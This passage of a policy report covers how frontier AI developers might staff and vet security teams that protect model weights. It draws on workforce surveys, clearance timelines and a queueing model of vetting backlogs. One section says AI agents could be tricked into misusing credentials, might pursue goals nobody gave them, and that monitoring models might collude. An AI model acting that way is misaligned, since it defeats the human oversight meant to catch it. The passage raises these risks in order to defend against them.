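Developers have also recruited senior people from larger companies and from government. Jason Clinton came to Anthropic after a long career at Google. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, joined its board in 2024. A director can press managers to take foreign spies seriously, but doesn't write detection rules or interview suspects. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to large technology companies with long-established security departments, so they can borrow specialists whom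 a younger company has to recruit.

### What a "workforce gap" measures

Headlines about a shortage of millions of security workers usually rely on estimates from ISC2, a body that certifies security professionals. ISC2 estimated the gap in a yearly series of surveys that included *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024). Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reports that the 2024 estimate was 4.8 million people, compared with 5.5 million already working in the field.

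ISC2 calculated the gap by asking how many security staff organisations needed to protect themselves properly, then subtracting the number at work. Suppose a hospital has six security staff and their manager thinks it needs ten, but the hospital can afford only one more. The hospital adds four people to the gap and one vacancy to the job market. If it freezes hiring, the vacancy disappears but the gap stays at four. The figure is therefore closer to a measure of how much security professionals would like employers to spend.

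ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) dropped the estimate because respondents now considered skills shortages a bigger problem than staff shortages. Of the 16,029 practitioners and managers ISC2 surveyed online in July and August 2025, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs in their teams, up from 44% a year earlier. They blamed a lack of people with the right skills (30%) about as often as a lack of money to hire enough staff (29%). Money is probably a smaller obstacle for frontier developers than for most respondents' employers, so the lack of skilled people is more relevant to them.

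The number of job adverts suggests a weaker market. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) reports that US employers posted 235,786 security jobs from January to September 2026, the lowest total for those months in four years. The staffing firm CyberSN produced the count from a commercial database, removing duplicates and sorting the adverts by the work they described. The total was 26% lower than in 2025, but 2025 was unusually strong, and the fall since 2024 was only about 4%. Adverts for AI security engineers more than tripled, to about 2,400. They made up only about 1% of the total, though many of the people a frontier developer would want do this kind of work.

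The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a much lower figure than CyberSN, but it counts fewer kinds of openings. ResumeGeni quotes the bureau's projection of 29% growth in jobs for information security analysts between 2024 and 2034, with about 16,000 openings a year. At the 2026 rate, CyberSN would count almost 20 times as many adverts in a year. The bureau's projection covers only that occupation, and many security engineers probably count as software developers or hardware engineers instead. It also includes only openings that come from growth or from people leaving the occupation. An analyst who moves from a bank to Anthropic creates a vacancy at the bank, which shows up in CyberSN's data but not in the bureau's projection.

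### Why beginners struggle while experts are scarce

An employer can reject hundreds of applicants for a junior job and still find nobody for a senior one. Security adverts with senior titles grew by 65% in the G7 countries over a year, compared with 5.9% for junior ones, according to a study by the Cisco-led AI Workforce Consortium, reported in SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). These figures seem to conflict with CyberSN's falling total for the United States, the largest G7 economy. However, the two counts cover different countries and periods, and employers may also be giving senior titles to jobs that previously didn't have them. The difference between senior and junior hiring is more convincing than the exact growth rates.

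Employers have good reasons to prefer experienced engineers. Beginners need supervision from senior engineers who are already short of time, and a mistake in a system that protects model weights could be very damaging. Tight budgets strengthen the preference, because a manager who can fill only one post will probably choose someone who needs little training. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents said their organisations had frozen security hiring in the past year.

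But this preference makes experts scarcer later, because the people with eight years' experience in 2034 will be those who are beginners today. Retraining is also becoming less common. ISACA (2025), another professional body, found that 29% of organisations trained other staff to move into security, down from 41% a year earlier.

Frontier developers' own infrastructure engineers are promising candidates for retraining in security. ISC2 found that 56% of security professionals had come from IT jobs. An engineer who has run a company's training clusters for three years knows how the weights move between machines, and the company has had that time to observe their conduct. The engineer would still have to learn how attackers think, and the infrastructure team would lose a good engineer. Retraining works less well for counterintelligence and for hardware security, which takes longer to learn.

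### Competition for cleared staff and between developers

OpenAI requires its special programs manager to have an active clearance when they apply, so it can't hire someone without one and wait for the clearance. Most candidates for the job already work for defence contractors, intelligence agencies or the military. In its advert for a personnel security specialist, OpenAI also looks for experience at a cleared defence contractor or in a similar setting. If OpenAI hires someone with this background, their old employer has to find another cleared worker or wait for a new hire to be cleared.

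This rivalry affects few of the jobs that protect model weights, because most of them don't require a clearance. Competition for experienced staff affects more of them. The main federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000, so Anthropic's lowest salary for an insider-risk investigator exceeds what most government counterintelligence officers can earn. A developer that recruits several of them becomes more secure, but the agencies lose people who might have warned every developer about foreign spies. The August 2026 version of the investigator advert, which Anthropic aimed at Boston, New York and Washington, asks for at least one or two years in the private sector. This may slightly limit the agencies' losses, because someone coming straight from the FBI wouldn't have that experience.

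Developers also compete with each other for security engineers. Suppose Anthropic hires five detection engineers from OpenAI. Anthropic can monitor its network better, but OpenAI spends months replacing them, and five people outside the company may know where its defences are weak. A foreign intelligence service that wants any frontier model can attack whichever company is easier to steal from, so the move might make the theft of a model more likely overall.

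Hiring from other industries avoids this problem, and the current market may favour it. A third of ISC2's respondents in cloud services reported security layoffs at their organisations in 2025. Cloud companies protect huge numbers of servers against capable attackers, so their former engineers should need less retraining than most. The fall in adverts since then suggests experienced people may also be easier to attract, at least in the common specialties.

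### From vacancy to useful work

ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025) surveyed more than 3,800 professionals, of whom 38% said their organisations took three to six months to fill entry-level jobs and 39% said the same of more experienced ones. Because these shares are so similar, slow approvals and long rounds of interviews may explain part of the delay, since a lack of qualified applicants should affect junior jobs much less. But the figures cover only one range of answers, so senior jobs could still take longer on average. They also reflect people's impressions across all kinds of employers, few of which were looking for engineers skilled in attacking chips.

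A new employee then has to learn what normal behaviour looks like. Copying a terabyte of data at two in the morning would be alarming at a bank, but at an AI developer it may be a researcher saving a training run. Until detection engineers can tell the difference, they will either have innocent colleagues investigated or switch off alerts that matter. Investigators have to learn who works on what, and hardware engineers have to study the servers and chips the company uses. Companies may also withhold access to the most sensitive systems until vetting is complete.

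It is unclear how long new security engineers at frontier developers take to learn the job, but three to six months seems a reasonable guess for an experienced engineer, and a beginner would need longer. If hiring takes five months, the new hire's notice period one month and learning the job four, a post approved in January does little for the company's security before November.

Rapid hiring also slows down existing staff. If a team of 40 hires another 40, and each newcomer takes up a fifth of one experienced colleague's time for six months, training them takes four person-years of work, or a tenth of what the original team does in a year. The team also needs more managers, who are specialists too. For one such post, Anthropic asks for at least four years managing security engineers and five years of hands-on work.

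Contractors can start sooner than employees and suit jobs with a clear end, such as testing a new server design. About a fifth of ISC2's survey respondents said their organisations outsourced work to make up for missing skills. For daily monitoring, though, a contractor has to learn the same things as an employee and may leave soon afterwards. Outside staff also need their own access, and the unauthorised group reportedly used such access to reach Mythos Preview.

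### How AI changes the work

AI models already do a good deal of security work at the companies that make them. Anthropic's application security advert describes Claude, the company's own model, as the team's main tool. Claude searches code for flaws, drafts fixes and makes the first assessment of bugs that outsiders report. Engineers review the results, decide which problems matter and handle the difficult cases. In principle, a small team could therefore cover much more software than it used to.

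It is less clear that this saves time across the profession. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals about AI's effect on their jobs. Of these, 35% were spending less time on hands-on work, 32% were spending more, and 33% reported no change. Only 26% thought AI had reduced the need for basic security skills. Someone has to recognise when the model is wrong, which is hard without having done the work.

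AI's ability to find flaws also creates more work. If AI cuts the effort of fixing each flaw by 90% but finds ten times as many, the team is as busy as before. The team also has to work faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. A company that used to patch its servers once a month may now have to do so the same day, including at weekends, and test each patch quickly enough that it doesn't break a training run.

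Security teams also have to watch AI agents. An agent that writes code or runs experiments needs credentials, just as an employee does, and an attacker could trick it into misusing them. The agent might also pursue goals that nobody gave it. Lisa Thiergart argued in *Security* that developers should treat their models as a new kind of insider. Background checks and interviews about foreign contacts don't apply to an agent, so developers rely on engineers to limit its access and record what it does. Other models can read most of those records, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that models might collude, so people also have to check the models that do the monitoring.

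The net effect probably differs between specialties. Adverts for penetration testers, who break into systems to find their weaknesses, fell by nearly half between 2025 and 2026. AI may be replacing some of this work, though part of the fall reflects a strong 2025. Detection engineers can use models for more of their routine sorting, but they now have to monitor AI agents as well as people. AI can help hardware engineers read firmware, but physically testing a chip still takes laboratory time. AI probably helps least with counterintelligence interviews, where employees must trust the investigator enough to admit, for example, that a foreign official has been visiting their parents.

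## What the cases share and how long hardening takes

A developer that has hired investigators still has to decide how they will work and how many people to check. Government clearances, the national laboratories, nuclear plants and brokerage firms provide four models that are already in use. The draft SenL tiers are a fifth, but they have mostly not been put into practice.

### Five vetting systems compared

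| | Security clearance (contractors) | National laboratories (foreign researchers) | Nuclear plants | Brokerage firms | SenL tiers (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Mostly DCSA | The laboratory, with file searches by other agencies | The plant or a firm it hires | The brokerage firm | The AI developer |
| Who decides | Government adjudicators | The laboratory or the Energy Department | A reviewing official at the plant | The firm hires and FINRA registers | The AI developer |
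| Government records | FBI and intelligence files | FBI and intelligence files, for some researchers | FBI fingerprint records and terrorist watchlist | FBI fingerprint records | None without government help |
| Non-citizens | Normally excluded | Can qualify, with fuller review for some countries | Can qualify | Can qualify | Unresolved |
| Typical time | 243 days for Top Secret, 197 for Secret | 45 to 60 days | Probably about a month | 48 hours for fingerprint results | Unknown |
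| Sharing between employers | New employer can accept the decision | Approval does not transfer | Plants can accept each other's checks | Shared record, but each firm checks again | No scheme yet |
| Appeal | Written reply and a hearing | Unclear | Review by the plant's management | Arbitration over disputed entries | None in the March 2026 draft |

The times measure different things. The 48 hours for brokers covers a single fingerprint search, while the 243 days runs from the opening of a case to the final decision.

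The faster systems reuse earlier vetting. A nuclear plant can accept another plant's recent checks, and a cleared worker can move within the Defense Department in up to two days. The faster systems also use narrower checks, such as whether someone's fingerprints match a criminal record, which don't require interviewing neighbours. They often let people, including new brokers and most federal workers, start work before the checks are complete.

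Letting staff start before vetting is finished is safe only if someone acts on a bad result. At about 20 American airports, auditors found that the Transportation Security Administration had not enforced its own screening rules and that some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). An AI developer could reduce this risk by making provisional access expire automatically, say after 60 days. If the security team forgot a case, the engineer's access to the model weights would still end, at the expense of some working time.

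The slower systems find out more because investigators interview people and search files closed to private employers. According to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, vetting for its agencies takes nine to 12 months on average. Some agencies add a polygraph and a psychological or medical exam, and applicants who already hold a clearance may not be vetted any faster.

Searching government records can be quick. The FBI returns fingerprint results in two days, but the national laboratories allow 45 to 60 days for a name search in other agencies' files. A computer can match fingerprints, but a reviewer probably has to decide whether an applicant is the person of the same name in an intelligence file, and the request waits until the reviewer gets to it.

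A developer could adopt narrow checks and provisional access by itself. According to Just Security, most of a developer's staff need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. A developer could also conduct interviews, if it can find good interviewers. Rival developers would have to agree to share records, and only the government can search intelligence files.

### Open cases and waiting time

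A rule from the study of queues, Little's law, links the size of a backlog to the length of the wait:

average wait = open cases ÷ cases finished per day

If a shop has 30 customers inside and two leave every minute, the average visit lasts 15 minutes. This calculation works however the shop is organised, as long as people arrive about as fast as they leave.

DCSA's figures allow a rough test of whether dividing open cases by the daily pace gives the average wait. In fiscal 2025, DCSA carried out 423,300 investigations into people's suitability for government jobs, according to ClearanceJobs. Including Secret and Top Secret investigations, the total was 992,500, or about 2,700 a day. At that pace, the 121,000 cases open at the end of June 2026 imply an average wait of 45 days. But DCSA reported averages of 57 days for Secret and 82 for Top Secret investigations that spring, or about 64 for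 the two combined.

Part of the gap comes from mixing different kinds of case. Many suitability investigations are probably simpler than clearance investigations, so they bring down the average. The Performance Accountability Council counted about 541,000 initial investigations at the Secret and Top Secret levels in the year to March 2026, or about 1,480 a day. Dividing the 121,000 open cases by that rate gives 82 days, which is too long because the open cases probably include some simpler ones. The reported 64 days falls between the two estimates.

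The 45-day estimate also combines one year's output with the next year's backlog. Open cases fell from 259,000 to 162,000 during fiscal 2025 and averaged about 218,000. That average gives a wait of 80 days. In the second half of that year, the fastest 90% of investigations took 62 to 68 days for Secret and 157 to 163 for Top Secret, so 80 days is a plausible average for all cases. GAO found errors in clearance data, so a closer match is unlikely.

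Open cases rose by a fifth between March and June 2026. By Little's law, investigations will eventually take about a fifth longer unless DCSA finishes cases faster. The Performance Accountability Council treats the inventory as a leading indicator for this reason. The calculation covers only the investigation. Initiation and adjudication add another 146 days to the average contractor's Top Secret case.

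### A developer with 300 sensitive posts

The same reasoning applies to a private vetting team. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 300 posts in its top tier and has not yet vetted anyone for them. A fifth of these staff leave and are replaced each year, or five a month. The developer's four investigators each have 18 working days a month for cases. A full first check takes seven days of an investigator's time, so the team finishes about ten checks a month.

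If nobody ever left, the team would need 30 months. But the replacements need vetting too, and they take up half of its capacity. Some existing staff leave before their turn comes, which helps a little. If the team always vets replacements first, and vetted and unvetted staff are equally likely to leave, then:

months needed = (*N* ÷ *h*) × ln(*c* ÷ (*c* − *h*))

Here *N* is the number of posts, *h* is the number of people hired each month, *c* is the number of cases finished each month, and ln is the natural logarithm. For this developer the answer is 60 × ln 2, or about 42 months.

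| Change | Cases finished a month | New staff a month | Months to vet everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| Double the investigators to eight | 20 | 5 | 17 |
| Halve the posts to 150 | 10 | 2.5 | 17 |
| Do both | 20 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Halve the investigators to two | 5 | 5 | Never |

Doubling the team cuts the time by more than half because the number of replacements to vet stays the same. After vetting replacements, the original team has time for five existing employees a month, and the larger team has time for 15. A team of two investigators would spend all its time on replacements.

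The developer can't double its team immediately. If new investigators take ten months to recruit and train, as security engineers might, the whole job takes about 22 months instead of 17. Halving the number of posts avoids that delay, but someone has to build an interface that lets the other 150 people work without direct access. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly restrictive personnel security can create single points of failure. If only two people may repair the system that stores the weights, and one falls ill and the other resigns, nobody is left to repair it.

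AI could also shorten each case. If tools like the DCSA ones Defense One described cut the work on a case from seven days to three and a half, the effect would be the same as doubling the number of investigators.

The order of vetting also matters. CISA is prioritizing operational teams and regional staff as it rebuilds its workforce, according to DiMolfetta. The developer could likewise start with the 40 people who can copy the weights. It would finish vetting them in four months if it vetted replacements for other posts later, though vetting all 300 would take as long as before.

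These estimates leave out repeat screening. Rescreening all 300 people on the SL5 draft's 13-month cycle would occupy about four investigators. Even after clearing everyone once, the developer would need about six investigators to handle both rescreening and new hires. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* offers one way to avoid this cycle, because a formal partnership with the government would follow the government's own rules, which now rely mainly on continuous vetting.

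### Two people in the room at all times

Staffing one post round the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. But employees take holidays, fall ill and attend training. If each is available for 85% of the year, the post needs 4.9 people, or about five. A rule that two people must always be present raises this to about ten for each room, so a company with three such rooms needs about 30.

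Slow vetting further increases the number of people the company needs. By Little's law, the number of people waiting equals the rate at which cases begin multiplied by the average wait. If a fifth of those 30 people leave each year, the company must replace six. If each replacement waits 243 days for vetting, an average of four posts will have nobody cleared to fill them, so the company needs about 34 people on its books to keep 30 at work. For the developer with 300 posts, the same turnover and wait would leave an average of 40 posts without a vetted employee.

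A company might need fewer staff if the final standard lets it lock the rooms at night. Thiergart and colleagues require two people "at all times", but it is unclear whether this applies to an empty room. The company would still need night staff, because the draft calls for alarms in these rooms and someone must respond within five minutes if protected material is left out, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Staffing a single guard post around the clock, seven days a week, takes another five people.

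### Whether six months is enough

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. Contractors' employees wait an average of 243 days, or about eight months, for an initial Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs. If a company submitted everyone's case on the day it decided, the average case would still finish about two months late.

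Planning for the average would also leave many people uncleared. The slowest tenth of DCSA's Top Secret investigations seem to take about 217 days. Adding contractors' average times for initiation and adjudication brings the total to about 363 days. To have nearly everyone cleared on time, the company would have to submit the cases about six months before its decision.

Even a Top Secret clearance might not be enough for SL5, which RAND compares with the protection given to Top Secret compartmented information. Access to such information requires a further approval, and a contractors' representative complained in NISPPAC (2026) that problems with the nomination process for this access had gone unresolved for more than a year.

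Clearances would fit within the six-month plan if the government met its own targets. It aims to complete high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, in 75 days from start to finish, according to the Performance Accountability Council. In early 2026 the fastest 90% of such cases took 148 days across the government, and contractors tend to wait longer. Under current law most of a developer's staff can't apply for clearances, so they would need a new legal route before these times mattered.

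A private system could meet the deadline with enough investigators. Eight could vet everyone in about 115 posts within six months, and vetting all 300 posts in that time would take about 20. Recruiting and training them might take ten months, so work on a private system also has to start before the decision.

Provisional access helps less at SL5 than elsewhere. Anyone without the top tier of vetting needs an escort who has it, so the company must vet a core group before it lets anyone else into the protected rooms. Ten people per room would be a sensible start, because the two-person rule requires about that many.

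Starting early would be cheap for the company. Vetting 300 people at seven days each takes just under ten years of investigators' time. That time would cost less than $3 million in base pay at the middle of the salary range Anthropic has advertised for an insider-risk investigator. The larger burden would fall on employees, who would have to disclose their debts and foreign contacts for a level of security the company might never adopt. The checks would also go out of date, so the company would have to repeat them until it decided whether to adopt that level.

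Waiting could do much more harm. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 is mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, and note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, by default, SL5 will probably come only after that point. A company that started vetting when its model reached that stage would have barely vetted staff guarding its most valuable asset for months.

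Vetting is unlikely to be the last part of SL5 to finish if the company starts it early enough. The task force is aiming to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029, while Gekker and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that it would take at least five years, which means 2031 or later. A team of eight investigators could finish well before either date. Vetting is more likely to delay SL4, which Gekker and colleagues estimated would take two to three years. A developer that wanted full checks on all 300 people but had only four investigators could have to wait for the checks to finish.

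### Measures that work sooner than vetting

Developers can protect their weights without knowing whom to trust. Nevo suggests limiting how fast data can leave, letting staff reach the weights only through interfaces that security teams have checked, and isolating the most sensitive systems from outside networks. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the only connection out of their enclave carries one megabit per second, copying them out would take anyone, vetted or not, about six months.

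The same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second. That is enough to send 30 tokens a second to each of about a thousand people or AI agents, but far too little for a popular chatbot. This limit would therefore be easier to use for a research model than for one the developer sells to the public.

Cutting access can also achieve more than vetting. If a foreign agent is equally likely to hold any of 300 posts, cutting the number of posts with direct access to the weights from 300 to 30 lowers the agent's chance of having that access by 90%. Vetting would have to catch nine agents in ten to do as well, and even in the National Research Council's optimistic example, the polygraph caught only eight in ten. In practice, the benefit would be smaller, because a foreign service would try to get its agent into one of the remaining 30 posts.

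These measures are often quicker, too. A manager can remove unused permissions in an afternoon, while investigators need months to vet everyone who holds them. Vetting also leaves some risk. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* concludes that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the insider threat, because foreign agents are difficult to catch.

This is a good argument for cutting access before the vetting is complete, but a weaker one for skipping the vetting, because someone has to run the controls. Isolation reduces the number of people a company has to trust, but it has to trust the remaining ones more, because an engineer who can set the limit on outgoing data may be able to raise it, and an administrator who manages the logs may be able to delete them.

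Cutting access also makes vetting easier. With only 30 posts to fill, the original four investigators could vet everyone in about three months instead of 42 months, and they would have time for deeper interviews and for checking records abroad. Keeping two people in each of three rooms round the clock takes about 30 people, so a company with three such rooms would struggle to cut much further.

### Measures that still wait for people

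A developer can use its existing staff to remove old permissions, put cameras in meeting rooms and require a second person to approve any copying of the weights. Alerts for unusual file transfers and secure start-up checks on servers need specialists, so a company without them might wait most of a year for someone who can do the work. Some hardware protections take longer still, and hiring more security staff wouldn't shorten the wait. Thiergart and colleagues point out that chip makers need to know about security features while they are designing a chip, years before a developer can install it.

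Several of the draft's technical controls also depend on people doing routine work. Software would screen incoming data for hidden attacks, but someone would have to review what it flagged, or at least a sample. Engineers would have to test and sign all code before it could run beside the weights. To move weights between sites faster than the data limit allowed, a company would have to send them on encrypted drives, and whoever handled the drives would need to be trustworthy. AI models could do some of this work, but the task force also treats a compromised model as a kind of insider threat, so leaving all of it to models would be risky.

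Developers have the fewest substitutes for vetting when they are protecting know-how, because a data limit can't stop a researcher from explaining a training method in conversation. Cutting the number of people with access to the weights from 300 to 30 doesn't change what the other 270 already know.
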